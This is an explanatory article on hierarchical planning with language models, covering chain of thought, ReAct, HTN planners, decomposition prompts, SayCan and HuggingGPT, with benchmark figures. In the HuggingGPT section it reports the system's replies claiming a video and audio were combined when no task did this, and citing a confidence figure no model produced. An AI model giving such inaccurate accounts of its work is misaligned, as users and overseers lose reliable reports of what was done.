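# Hierarchical planning with language models: a broad plan first, detailed steps after

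## Single-pass reasoning and hierarchical planning

In hierarchical planning with language models, a model first writes a coarse plan for a request, and the system later expands each entry into concrete actions, such as a web search, a click or a code edit. The idea of planning on several levels is about fifty years old. Language models revived it from 2022 on because they can write a plausible plan for almost any request without anyone first describing the subject to them in a formal language. Two simpler alternatives are to have the model reason through the whole request in one pass, or to have it choose one action at a time and read each result before choosing the next.

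A *language model* is a program that continues text. It takes a *prompt*, which is text from a person or another program, and produces a reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its *context window* is the maximum amount of text it can process at once. On its own, a model can only produce text. Developers let it do more by wrapping it in an ordinary program that handles *tool calls*. When the model outputs a function's name and inputs in an agreed format, the program runs the function, such as a flight search, and adds the result to the prompt for the next call to the model.

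*Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, defines an *agent* as a system in which the model directs its own process and tool use. It describes most agents as just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". If developers have fixed the steps in code beforehand, the guide calls the system a *workflow*. Hierarchical planners have features of both, since a model writes the steps and ordinary code may then run them.

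### One request, run three ways

Suppose someone asks for a three-day trip to Lisbon in May, for one person, for less than €700. (The prices that follow are invented.)

The simplest way to plan the trip is with a single *chain of thought*, reasoning that a model writes out step by step before its answer. The model puts the flight at €180, two nights in a hotel at €220, food at €135 and trams and museums at €60. The total is €595, well within the budget. The arithmetic is right, and the model may even correct an addition error if it makes one. But every price comes from the model's training text. If the cheapest fare today is €310, the trip costs €725, and the model can't detect the difference by reasoning alone.

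Chains of thought became standard after Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples with their intermediate steps into the prompt. They found that the largest models more than doubled their score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. To test whether extra tokens to compute with were enough, they had the model write a row of dots instead of reasoning. To test whether the examples only helped the model recall what it knew, they moved the reasoning after the answer. Neither variant did much better than no chain at all, which suggests that the steps need real content and need to come first. Developers now train *reasoning models* to write long chains without any examples in the prompt.

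One small mistake can also make a chain go wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led to wrong answers and judged 46% of them almost correct, except for a minor mistake such as a calculation error or a missing step. Without outside feedback, the model has to find such mistakes by rereading its own text.

The second way is the *ReAct loop*, in which a model writes a thought, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. For the trip, the model might first note that the fare is the biggest unknown, then search for flights. The search returns €310. The next call includes that fare in the prompt, so the model can work out that €390 remains. Food and sights take €195 of it, which leaves €195 for two nights. The model searches for rooms under €97 a night and finds one at €90, which brings the total to €685. The loop can adjust the plan to an unexpected fare, which the single chain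 had no way to detect.

The model can also commit to a step too early. Suppose it buys the ticket before checking hotels, and a festival has filled the cheap ones. The cheapest room left is €160 a night, and after paying for both, the traveller has €70 for three days of food and everything else. A thought such as "check the rooms before paying" would have prevented this, but nothing in the loop requires the model to generate one.

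The third way starts with a *planner*, the model or the call to a model that writes the coarse plan. Its reply might be:

1. Find fares for every possible pair of dates.
2. Find room prices for the same dates.
3. List sights, with prices and closing days.
4. Choose the dates, flight and room that fit €700 (needs 1, 2 and 3).
5. Book, and write the day-by-day itinerary (needs 4).

Each entry is a *subtask*. The *executor* that carries it out may be a tool, another program or a model. This plan is a *task graph* because each subtask lists the subtasks whose output it needs, and none depends on itself, directly or indirectly. A program can use the graph to work out that the first three subtasks may run at the same time and that the fourth has to wait. If the chosen room sells out before booking, the system can repeat the room search and the choice that depends on it, and keep the fares and the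 list of sights.

However, the planner wrote all this before seeing any prices. If an airline strike means that the fare search returns nothing, a system that only follows its list will keep collecting hotel prices even though the planned trip is no longer possible. To recover, it needs *replanning*, which means changing the remaining plan after seeing the result of a step. In this case, the system calls the planner again with the empty search result, and the planner replaces flights with trains. Developers have to build replanning as an extra component, whereas a ReAct loop can change course at every step.

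### What the ReAct loop gained and lost

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) named and defined the loop. At step *t*, an agent has a context *c* containing all its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language. An action from *L*, called a thought, doesn't change the outside world and so returns no observation, but it joins the context and affects what the agent does next.

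They compared the loop with a plain chain of thought on two kinds of question. The model in the loop could search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, or finish with an answer. On FEVER, a test of checking claims, ReAct scored 60.9% against 56.3% for the chain. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more articles, it scored slightly lower, 27.4% against 29.4%. Those scores belong to a 2022 model and matter little now. The failures are more instructive. The researchers sorted 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method by hand:

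| Cause of failure on HotpotQA | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Faulty reasoning, including repeated steps | 16% | 47% |
| Search that returned nothing useful | – | 23% |
| Right answer that did not match the answer key | 28% | 29% |

Access to outside information removed the invented facts, and faulty reasoning became the largest cause of failure. In some of these failures, the model kept repeating the same thought and action, an error peculiar to the loop. Combining the methods gave the best prompting results, for instance by running ReAct and falling back on a majority vote over many separate reasoning chains when it ran out of steps.

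Researchers dispute how much the thoughts themselves contribute. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, Yao and colleagues had the model write occasional thoughts that broke the goal into subgoals and kept track of them. With the best of six prompts, the model finished 71% of 134 games, against 45% with the thoughts removed and 53% when thoughts could only restate the surroundings and the current subgoal. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied parts of the prompts and traced the performance mainly to how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Swapping in synonyms was enough to disrupt it. If that is right, the ALFWorld result is weak evidence that mixing thoughts with actions makes a model plan better. A loop still has the simpler advantage of letting the model find out about the €310 fare.

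The lasting criticism of ReAct is that it is short-sighted. *ReCode* (2025) divides most agents into ReAct loops and agents with explicit planners, and presents the planners as a response to the loop's lack of foresight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists getting stuck in loops among ReAct's weaknesses, along with the expense of processing the entire history again on every call.

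### The differences in control

| | Single-pass chain of thought | ReAct loop | Hierarchical planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | One | One per action | One for the plan, plus the executors' calls and any replanning |
| When outside information enters | Before the reasoning starts, in the prompt | After every action | While subtasks run; it changes the plan only through replanning |
| Can a program read the plan? | Not reliably; any plan is loose prose | Not reliably; any plan sits in the thoughts | Yes, if the planner writes in a fixed format |
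| Can parts run in parallel? | No | Not in the basic loop | Yes, where subtasks do not need each other's output |
| Can the system redo one part alone? | No, it has to run the whole chain again | It can repeat an action, but the old attempt stays in the history | Yes, together with whatever used that part's output |

The first row covers several kinds of executor. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes executors ranging from a simple program that calls ready-made functions, to a small model that matches each plan entry to a tool, to a full ReAct agent for each subtask. The number of model calls per subtask, *e*, is zero for the program, one for the small model, and equal to the number of actions for the ReAct agent. The total is one call for the plan, the sum of all the *e*'s, and one more for each round of replanning. A hierarchical system therefore makes fewer calls than a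 loop only when its executors are simple, and it will probably make more if every subtask has its own ReAct agent.

It may still come out cheaper, because the calls are shorter. Say each step adds 500 tokens of history. Over ten steps, a single loop rereads 22,500 tokens of it in total. Two executors that take five steps each, and see only their own history, reread 10,000 between them. (The plan and the task description add something to both sides.)

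As that last design shows, the ReAct loop and hierarchical planning can be combined. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that the recommended approach in LangGraph, a software library for building agents, is to plan at the top level and run a ReAct loop inside each step. Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025), in *SCOPE*, distinguish planners that lay out all subgoals in advance from planners that produce each subgoal only after seeing the result of the last one. The second kind resembles a ReAct loop, but it is still hierarchical because one upper-level decision can govern many lower-level actions.

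The third row also needs a qualification, because a program that can read a plan may never do so. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes a plan that is only in the model's prompt from one that determines what runs next.

### Planning inside a chain of thought

A model reasoning in a single pass may still plan. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split the written reasoning of five models into small pieces and labelled what each piece does and how it connects to earlier ones. They needed a label for planning, as well as labels for linking a coarse plan to a finer subplan, linking a plan to the step that implements it, and replacing one plan with another. These labels cover most of the vocabulary of hierarchical planning, and they all describe text produced in one continuous generation.

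In the same traces, the reasoning models often correct themselves. Across 1,260 of them, covering math, science and argument, the models checked an intermediate step about 19 times per trace and a finished answer about 6 times. About 80% of their erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. A chain of thought can therefore respond fairly well to its own earlier steps, but not to outside information such as the price of a flight.

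*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models wrote out the deeper consequences of moves in their reasoning traces but mostly chose as if they had not. The researchers had models play four-in-a-row on a small board and extracted the moves and replies they considered from 9,696 traces. On average the models looked at most 1.8 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, while earlier work had put people at four to six. The researchers then tried to predict each chosen move from the whole tree of considered moves and from its first level alone. The first level predicted better for every model. On turns where the two predictions differed, only the first-level prediction was right 1,236 times, and only the full-tree prediction was right 512 times.

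This result comes from one board game, and the analysis had to exclude the leading commercial models because only summaries of their reasoning are available. It may not hold for travel bookings or for the strongest models of late 2026. It does show that the plan a model writes can fail to control what it does, even within a single reply.

Hierarchical planning differs from single-pass reasoning in having a controller outside the model's stream of text that can read the plan, assign its steps and return the results. The 2023 Plan-and-Solve prompt is still single-pass because it asks for a plan and its solution in one reply.

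### Where the idea came from

In 1975 a program called NOAH introduced what became *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) describes its parts. A *primitive task* is one that the system can execute directly. A *compound task* has to be broken down first, and a *method* is a recipe for breaking it down. In one of the paper's examples, arranging a trip involves booking a flight, reserving a hotel, renting a car and sightseeing. Reserving the hotel in turn involves searching, registering, logging in and booking. The planner keeps breaking down compound tasks until only primitive tasks remain. A task may have several methods, and the planner may then have to pick out those whose preconditions hold (*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, 2026).

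The precision lies at the bottom. Every primitive task has an operator that lists its *preconditions*, the facts that must be true or false before it can run, and its *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. If *s* is the set of facts true now, running the operator yields a new state:

*s′* = (*s* without the facts the operator makes false) ∪ (the facts it makes true)

A planner can chain these updates to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions without carrying any of them out. If "buy ticket" has the effect of lowering the remaining budget by €310, and "book room" has the precondition that the budget covers the room and three days' food, the planner finds the Lisbon trap before anyone buys anything. It then backs up and tries other dates.

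That foresight depends on people writing the operators and methods, and the guarantee holds only if what they write is correct. Georgievski and Aiello recall that the organisers of a planning competition in 2000 disqualified SHOP, a well-known HTN planner, because flaws in its hand-written knowledge led it to produce plans that did not solve the problems. Such planners also need all relevant information before planning begins, so in the example someone would have to enter the festival-weekend hotel prices first.

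A second ancestor comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn to act from rewards. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, also began with a traveller, who decides whether to make a journey, then whether to fly or drive, and so on down to the muscle movements needed to pick up a telephone. Their term for a course of action that lasts several steps is an *option*, and it has three components:

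- an initiation set *I*, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy *π*, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs;
- a termination condition *β*, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

For an option to open a door, *I* is the set of states in which there is a door, *π* is the policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and *β* is the condition that the door is open. Unlike a fixed list of steps, an option responds to what happens while it runs. Sutton and colleagues also showed that a system can do better than its original plan by interrupting an option partway, which is similar to replanning.

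An entry in a language model's plan is very often just a label, unlike an option in reinforcement learning, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says "is not just a label". For example, "Find a hotel" does not specify what must be true before the search makes sense, what will be true afterwards, or how to tell when it is finished. Some designs specify some of this. In Lu and colleagues' system, a lower-level agent works on one subgoal at a time until a small program confirms that the subgoal holds or a step limit runs out, which amounts to an explicit termination condition.

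*ChatHTN* (2025) starts with an HTN planner and asks ChatGPT for a decomposition only where the planner has no method of its own, on the reasoning that language models are good at producing plausible plans but cannot guarantee that a plan achieves its goal. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025) describes how the system guards against bad suggestions. Each compound task has stated preconditions and effects. For example, rescuing a survivor requires a safe haven and a known location for the survivor, and must end with the survivor at the haven. After the steps that ChatGPT proposes, the planner inserts a *verifier task*, whose only function is to require the stated effects as its own preconditions. If the proposed steps would leave the survivor anywhere else, the verifier task cannot run, and the planner backtracks before anyone has acted on the plan. A person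 still has to define each task's effects, and nobody has done this for most of the tasks people give language models.

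## Prompts that ask for a plan first, 2022 to early 2023

In 2022, researchers found that a language model could produce a plan from a few worked examples in its prompt, without hand-written task definitions. By 2023, two sentences could replace the examples. Some researchers wanted better answers to puzzles and math problems. Others wanted actions for a household robot, where, unlike in arithmetic, a step can make sense and still be impossible to carry out.

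### Least-to-most prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting often fails on problems longer than the examples in the prompt. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* with a task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a list, so "think, machine, learning" becomes "keg". Given chain-of-thought examples of two- and three-word lists, the model solved 84.2% of four-word lists but only 31.8% of twelve-word lists.

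Their alternative, *least-to-most prompting*, has two stages. The first prompt holds examples of breaking a problem down, followed by the new problem, and the model replies with a list of easier subproblems. In the puzzle these are ever longer pieces of the word list. The second prompt holds examples of solving subproblems, then any subproblems already solved, with their answers, and then the next one. A program sends this second prompt once per subproblem:

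1. For "think, machine", the last letters are "k" and "e", so the answer is "ke".
2. For "think, machine, learning", the earlier answer is "ke" and the new letter is "g", so the answer is "keg".

Each new call only has to add one letter, however long the list gets. All scores below come from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 generation.

| Test | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
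| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| SCAN, long commands | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| DROP, football passages | 59.6% | 73.4% |
| DROP, other passages | 74.8% | 82.5% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K, problems with 5 or more steps | 39.1% | 45.2% |

In SCAN, the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of moves (jump, look, look, look). Both methods used the same translation examples, but only least-to-most prompting broke the command down first, so the decomposition must explain the rise in accuracy from 16.2% to 99.7%. DROP consists of questions about a passage, and the researchers used those with numerical answers.

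The result on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, is much weaker. Least-to-most prompting solved about 20 more of the 1,319 problems than chain-of-thought prompting overall, but did slightly worse on two-step problems. For this test, the researchers merged the two stages, so the model wrote the subproblems and their solutions in one reply.

The errors had different causes in different tests. In the letter puzzle, the model broke down every list correctly, so its mistakes came from carrying out the steps, mostly by dropping or doubling a letter while joining. On GSM8K, once a person supplied the decomposition, the model could solve almost every problem it had failed. This suggests that its plans were at fault, though Zhou and colleagues observe that a good decomposition of a math problem already contains much of the solution. They also found that decomposition examples transfer poorly, so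 examples from math problems don't teach a model how to break down a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

### Decomposed prompting

Least-to-most prompting uses the same solving prompt for every subproblem. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, gave each kind of subtask a prompt of its own. A *decomposer* prompt shows the model which subtasks to use and in what order. The model writes one subtask, with a label for the prompt or program that should handle it. A controller program reads the label, sends the subtask there, adds the answer to the decomposer prompt and calls the model for the next subtask. To get the initials of "Jack Ryan", separated by a space, the system goes through three subtasks:

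1. *split*: list the words, which gives "Jack" and "Ryan".
2. *str_pos*, once for each word: find the first letter, which gives "J" and "R".
3. *merge*: join them with a space, which gives "J R".

The model then writes an end marker, and the controller returns the last answer.

A handler can break its subtask down further. The GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 was poor at finding a letter by its position in a word, such as the third letter. The researchers therefore split this subtask into two easier ones, writing out the letters with their positions and then picking the right entry from the list. They left the rest of the system unchanged.

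They also wrote the whole procedure as a single chain of thought, to find out whether the separate prompts mattered or only the more careful procedure. Decomposed prompting still did better at joining letters. Its examples contained three words, and its accuracy stayed close to 100% on lists of four and five, where the single chains got noticeably worse. One likely reason is that a separate prompt can hold more examples of the hard subtask, and more varied ones. The drawback is that somebody has to write all those prompts.

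A handler can also be ordinary software, such as a search engine. To find the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made, the decomposer first generates a question about its manufacturer. The search returns Mack Rides, and the decomposer then generates a question about where Mack Rides is based. A single search with the original question might miss the page about Mack Rides, because the question doesn't contain the company's name. On three sets of such questions and with two models, decomposition beat searching with the whole question in every case except a rough tie on HotpotQA.

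Khot and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 36% to 50.6%, and on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems, from 78% to 95%, by adding a second prompt that extracted the answer from the finished reasoning. The usual scoring script looked for a number after the words "answer is" and missed correct answers phrased differently. These gains therefore had nothing to do with planning.

Both methods produce an *enforced plan*, one that the surrounding program uses to decide what runs next, though least-to-most prompting does so only when it keeps its two stages separate. Least-to-most prompting fixes the whole list of subproblems before solving any of them, whereas the decomposer writes each subtask after receiving the previous answer.

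### Plan-and-Solve

In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) used no examples or controllers. A popular way to get a chain of thought at the time was to append "Let's think step by step" to the question. The researchers read 100 replies to GSM8K problems that the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 had produced this way, and 46 were wrong. They attributed 27 of these to misunderstanding the problem, 12 to a missing step and 7 to a calculation error. They reasoned that a plan should help with the missing steps.

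So they replaced the phrase with two sentences. The first is "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem." The second tells the model to carry out the plan step by step. One of their examples concerns Grace, who weighs 125 pounds, and Alex, who weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. A reply in the intended form would go like this:

- Plan: work out Alex's weight, then add Grace's.
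- Solution: Alex weighs 4 × 125 − 2 = 498 pounds. Together they weigh 125 + 498 = 623 pounds.

A longer version, PS+, also tells the model to extract the relevant numbers and pay attention to intermediate calculations. All the scores here are for text-davinci-003:

| Prompt | GSM8K | Average of six math sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 56.4% | 70.4% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 58.2% | 72.9% |
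| PS+ | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Worked chain-of-thought examples | 58.4% | 77.6% |

A short instruction thus did nearly as well as a set of handwritten examples, which was convenient in 2023. The evidence that planning caused the gain is weaker. On GSM8K, the plain planning prompt solved about 24 more problems out of 1,319, which could be chance, although it also did better on the other five sets. In a sample of 100 problems, it reduced missing-step errors only from 12 to 10.

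PS+ did better, but it changes several things at once and its score depends on the exact phrasing. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, three versions of PS+ scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%, and only the 46.0% appears in the main results. Taking a majority vote over ten replies helped far more than any change of wording. With voting, "Let's think step by step" reached 70.7% on GSM8K and PS+ reached 73.7%.

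Plan-and-Solve is still single-pass, because its second call to the model only extracts the final number from the finished text. The plan can influence the solution that follows it, but no program reads the plan, passes its entries on or checks that the solution covers them. It is a *plan in context*, text that the model may follow or ignore. Nothing in the setup required a plan, and Wang and colleagues found none in 10 of the 100 replies they examined.

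These scores are now out of date, since grade-school word problems no longer challenge leading models. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that explicitly asking reasoning models to think step by step helped only marginally and made replies take 20% to 80% longer. Worked examples have also become less useful, at least in math. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues found that they improved the Qwen2.5 models' reasoning no more than a plain instruction did.

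Those findings concern ordinary chain-of-thought prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts that ask for a plan. Still, the reasoning traces that Lee and colleagues labelled already contained plans and subplans, so two sentences asking for a plan would probably add little for models like these.

### Plans that read well but can't run

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) wanted plans that an agent could carry out in VirtualHome, a simulated household, whereas a plan for a math problem only has to lead to the right number. The simulator accepts 42 basic actions, such as walking, opening and grabbing, each applied to objects it supports. Without further training, the model received a prompt containing one household task with its steps, followed by the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast".

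They measured the correctness and executability of plans for 88 tasks. Ten people judged correctness, meaning whether the steps would complete each task. A plan was executable if the simulator could parse every step and run it without breaking a rule, such as by taking milk from a closed fridge. The largest GPT-3 model scored 77.9% on correctness and 7.8% on executability. Human plans, written in an interface that allowed only valid actions, scored 70.1% and 100%.

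Some steps failed because of their wording, though a person reading the plan would hardly notice the problems. The simulator could parse "walk to bedroom" but not "I first walk to the bedroom". Other steps used words the simulator had no entry for, as in "microwave the chocolate milk", or the wrong verb, as in "open TV" for switching it on.

Huang and colleagues' remedy was to match every step to the closest allowed action. They listed all 47,522 combinations of action and object. A second language model turned each of these, and each phrase from the planner, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method then builds the plan one step at a time:

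1. The planner writes several candidate phrases for the next step.
2. The program compares every candidate *p* with every allowed action *a* and picks the action with the highest score:

   score(*a*) = the maximum over *p* of [ *C*(*p*, *a*) + *β* · *P*(*p*) ]

3. The program adds the chosen action to the prompt in place of the planner's own phrase, and the planner continues from there.

Here *C* is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *P* is the average log-probability that the planner gave to the tokens of the phrase, and *β* sets the weight of *P* in the score. If no action scores high enough, the plan ends. The program also chooses an example similar to the new task to include in the prompt.

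Executability rose from 7.8% to 73.1%, but correctness fell from 77.9% to 66.1%. Without the third step, executability reached only 40.1%. The matching did badly on phrases such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which no single allowed action covers. Some plans also ended too early, partly because the simulator lacked an action or object they needed.

Executability alone can be misleading. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, a much smaller model, scored 39.4% without any matching, mostly by repeating the plan for the example task. The matching also compares only wording and ignores what is in the room, so "grab milk" is allowed even when there is no milk.

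### SayCan

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) dealt with that blind spot on a real robot with one arm and a wheeled base, which worked in an office kitchen. Language models gave poor advice there. In response to "I spilled my drink, can you help?", GPT-3 suggested a vacuum cleaner, and another model, FLAN, apologised for the spill (Ichter and Hausman, 2022, *Towards Helpful Robots*).

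The SayCan system starts from a fixed list of skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge". The language model, Google's PaLM, doesn't write the next step freely. Instead, the program reads off how probable PaLM makes each label as the next entry in the robot's list of steps, so every step in the plan is a skill on the list. A second estimate gives the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position. The program multiplies the two:

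score(skill) = *p*(label | instruction, steps so far) × *p*(success | current state, label)

The product rests on a simple assumption. A skill that fails makes no progress, and a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability that it was the right one to choose. Suppose the robot is asked to help with the spill and is standing where no sponge is in view. (The numbers are invented.)

| Skill | Language score | Chance of success | Product |
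|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

If the program used only the language score, the robot would reach for a sponge that isn't there. Using the product, the program selects "find a sponge" instead. Once the robot has gone to the sponge, the program adds that step to the prompt and scores every skill again. The chance of successfully picking up the sponge might now be 0.90, and the program selects that skill. In the actual experiment, the robot found a sponge, picked it up, brought it to the user and stopped.

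The chance of successfully picking something up comes from a *value function*, a network that estimates future reward from the camera image. The researchers trained it with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that its output would track the chance of success. They then rescaled the output, treating 0.2 or less as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain. Other skills got simpler rules. The score for going somewhere depended on distance, putting an object down always counted as possible, and "done" had a fixed value of 0.1. The second factor is therefore partly hand-tuned and only loosely a probability.

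Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions. Human raters judged separately whether it had chosen the right skills and whether the robot had done what the user wanted:

| Setting | Right plan | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen | 81% | 60% |

Moving to the real kitchen barely affected the plans, but the robot carried them out less reliably. The gap between planning and execution was wider when the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers. Every plan was right over 21 requests, but the robot completed 33% of the requests.

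In the mock kitchen, PaLM's language score alone gave the right plan 67% of the time. Letting the model write freely and matching each step to the nearest skill, roughly Huang and colleagues' approach, gave 74%, and the full system gave 84%. The difference was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it already held the can it was supposed to put on the counter. The full system planned 64% of these correctly, nearest-skill matching 36% and the language score alone 18%. The sample is small, but these are the instructions where one would expect an estimate of what is possible to help most. Ichter and Hausman report that a weaker language model, FLAN, gained even more from the estimate overall, going from 38% to 70%.

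The researchers attributed 65% of the remaining errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates. On long tasks, the system's usual mistake was stopping too soon, for example after bringing one of two requested objects. It also struggled with requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Chain-of-thought prompting, in which PaLM wrote a short explanation of the request before scoring the skills, helped with these.

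SayCan works on two levels, since separate controllers turn each chosen skill into movements of the arm and base. But it doesn't write the whole plan in advance, and the product covers only the next skill, so a choice that looks good now may leave the robot badly placed for the step after it. SayCan also has no reliable way to respond when a skill fails despite a high estimate. If the robot drops the sponge, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as completed, and only the success estimates for the next skills can reflect the change.

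Both ways of matching plans to actions need a list of everything the agent can do, and SayCan also needs an estimate of how likely each action is to succeed. People recorded 68,000 demonstrations for the robot's learned skills alone, by steering ten robots over 11 months. Nobody can list every possible web search or code edit in advance, and most software tools don't provide an estimate of whether a call will succeed.

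## HuggingGPT: one plan written as a graph of tasks

SayCan and the VirtualHome agent each depended on a list of actions that researchers had written for one robot or simulator. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, first released in March 2023) used an existing list, the trained AI models that developers share on the website Hugging Face. The site sorts models by type of task, such as describing an image or reading a text aloud, and most come with a written description. ChatGPT could handle only text at the time, so the researchers made it the planner and used models from Hugging Face as executors for images, sound and video. The system covered 24 types of task.

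### From request to reply

HuggingGPT works in four stages: task planning, model selection, task execution and response generation. In the first, the language model receives the user's request together with the list of task types, a few sample requests with correct plans, and the earlier conversation, in case the user refers back to a previous picture. It replies with a list in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Each entry has four fields:

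| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| task | One of the 24 types, such as image-to-text |
| id | A number that identifies the entry |
| dep | The ids of the tasks that must finish first, or −1 if there are none |
| args | The inputs: a text, or the location of an image, audio or video file |

The planner can't give the location of a file that doesn't exist yet, so it writes a tag, which is the word "resource" in angle brackets followed by the id of the task that will produce the file. When that task finishes, the program replaces the tag with the result.

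In the second stage, the language model picks a model for each task. Hugging Face has far too many models for their descriptions to fit into one prompt, so the program keeps only those of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads and shows the language model the top few as a multiple-choice question. Shen and colleagues treat downloads as a rough sign of quality, but a specialised model that few people have downloaded may never reach the shortlist. Developers can add a new model by supplying its description, without rewriting any prompts.

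An ordinary program carries out the third stage. It runs some models on local machines and others on Hugging Face's servers, and it can start any task whose inputs are ready. Finally, the language model receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and their results, and writes a reply to the user.

### Six tasks in four rounds

The paper's main example asks for a picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as a boy in a supplied photo, and then for a spoken description of the new picture. HuggingGPT turns this into six tasks. With the task names in plain words, the plan could look like this:

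| id | task | dep | args |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Detect pose | −1 | The boy's photo |
| 1 | Generate image from pose and text | 0 | resource-0, "a girl reading a book" |
| 2 | Detect objects | 1 | resource-1 |
| 3 | Classify image | 1 | resource-1 |
| 4 | Write caption | 1 | resource-1 |
| 5 | Turn text into speech | 4 | resource-4 |

The order follows from the third column. A task with no dependencies belongs to round 1, and any other task comes one round after the latest task it depends on:

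round(*t*) = 1 + the maximum of round(*d*) over all tasks *d* that *t* depends on

Pose detection is therefore in round 1 and image generation in round 2. The three analyses of the new picture need only that picture, so they run in parallel in round 3. Speech comes in round 4 because the caption must exist before it can be read aloud. The six tasks take four rounds because the longest chain of dependencies has four tasks.

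Running tasks in parallel saves little time here. Suppose the six tasks take 2, 10, 3, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, in the order of the table. Running them in parallel would cut the total only from 21 seconds to 17, because four of the six form a single chain. A request to caption 20 separate photos would save much more time.

HuggingGPT may not save calls to the language model either. It makes one call for the plan, up to six to choose models and one for the reply, for a total of at most eight. A ReAct loop with the same tools would need about seven, one for each action and one to finish.

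### Nothing goes back to the planner

The planner writes the whole plan before any task has run. Suppose the image generator draws the girl without a book. The caption would probably reveal the mistake, but the system would still read it aloud, because no step returns the caption to the planner. The format also has no field for a condition, so it can't express a plan that depends on a result, such as copying the pose if the photo shows only one person and making a plain portrait otherwise.

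The released program, *awesome chat*, follows the same design when a task fails. It stores the error message as the task's result and counts the task as finished, so the tasks that depend on it still start. If a tag refers to a missing output, the program may substitute the failed task's input. In the example, if pose detection failed, the image generator would get the boy's photo instead of his pose. The language model receives the error only in the last stage, when it can report the problem to the user but can't repair the plan.

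The program also has a crude safeguard against circular plans. If a task depends on itself or on a task with a higher id, the program deletes all of that task's dependencies and starts it at once. This prevents a deadlock, but the task may run without an input it needs.

Shen and colleagues compared HuggingGPT with AutoGPT, an agent from the same spring that chooses its tasks one at a time. Such an agent makes many more calls to the language model, and they warned that a single wrong prediction could trap it in an endless loop. A complete plan takes one call, but nothing guarantees that every step in it is right. They considered neither approach clearly better.

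The final stage can also introduce mistakes, even in the paper's own showcase examples. One user asked for a dubbed video of an astronaut walking in space. The plan had one task for the video and one for the audio, and the reply stated that the two had been combined, though no task had done this. In another example, one model classified an animal as a tiger while the captioning model labeled it a zebra. The reply correctly identified the animal as a tiger, but also reported 77.8% confidence that it was lying down, a figure that none of the models had produced. The model that answered questions about the image had ranked "sitting" first, at 82.9%, and "laying down" second, at 73.9%.

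An unnecessary task can spoil a good result too. *JARVIS*, the public page that documents the code, includes a chat where a user asks for the names in a passage about Iron Man. The first model found five names. The plan also contained a question-answering task, which failed because it had no passage to work from, and the system ended its reply by telling the user it couldn't fulfil the request.

### How good were the plans?

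Shen and colleagues first tested the planning stage alone. They collected 3,497 requests and had GPT-4 write the reference plans, so a model's score on this set measures its agreement with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 named the same task as GPT-4 on 52.6% of the 1,450 requests that needed one task.

For a better answer key, experts wrote plans for 46 complex requests. In 24 of them the tasks form a single sequence, and in the other 22 they form a graph with branches. The table gives each model's accuracy:

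| Planner | Sequential requests | Graph requests |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7b | 0% | 4.17% |
| Vicuna-7b | 7.45% | 10.12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.18% | 20.83% |
| GPT-4 | 41.36% | 58.33% |

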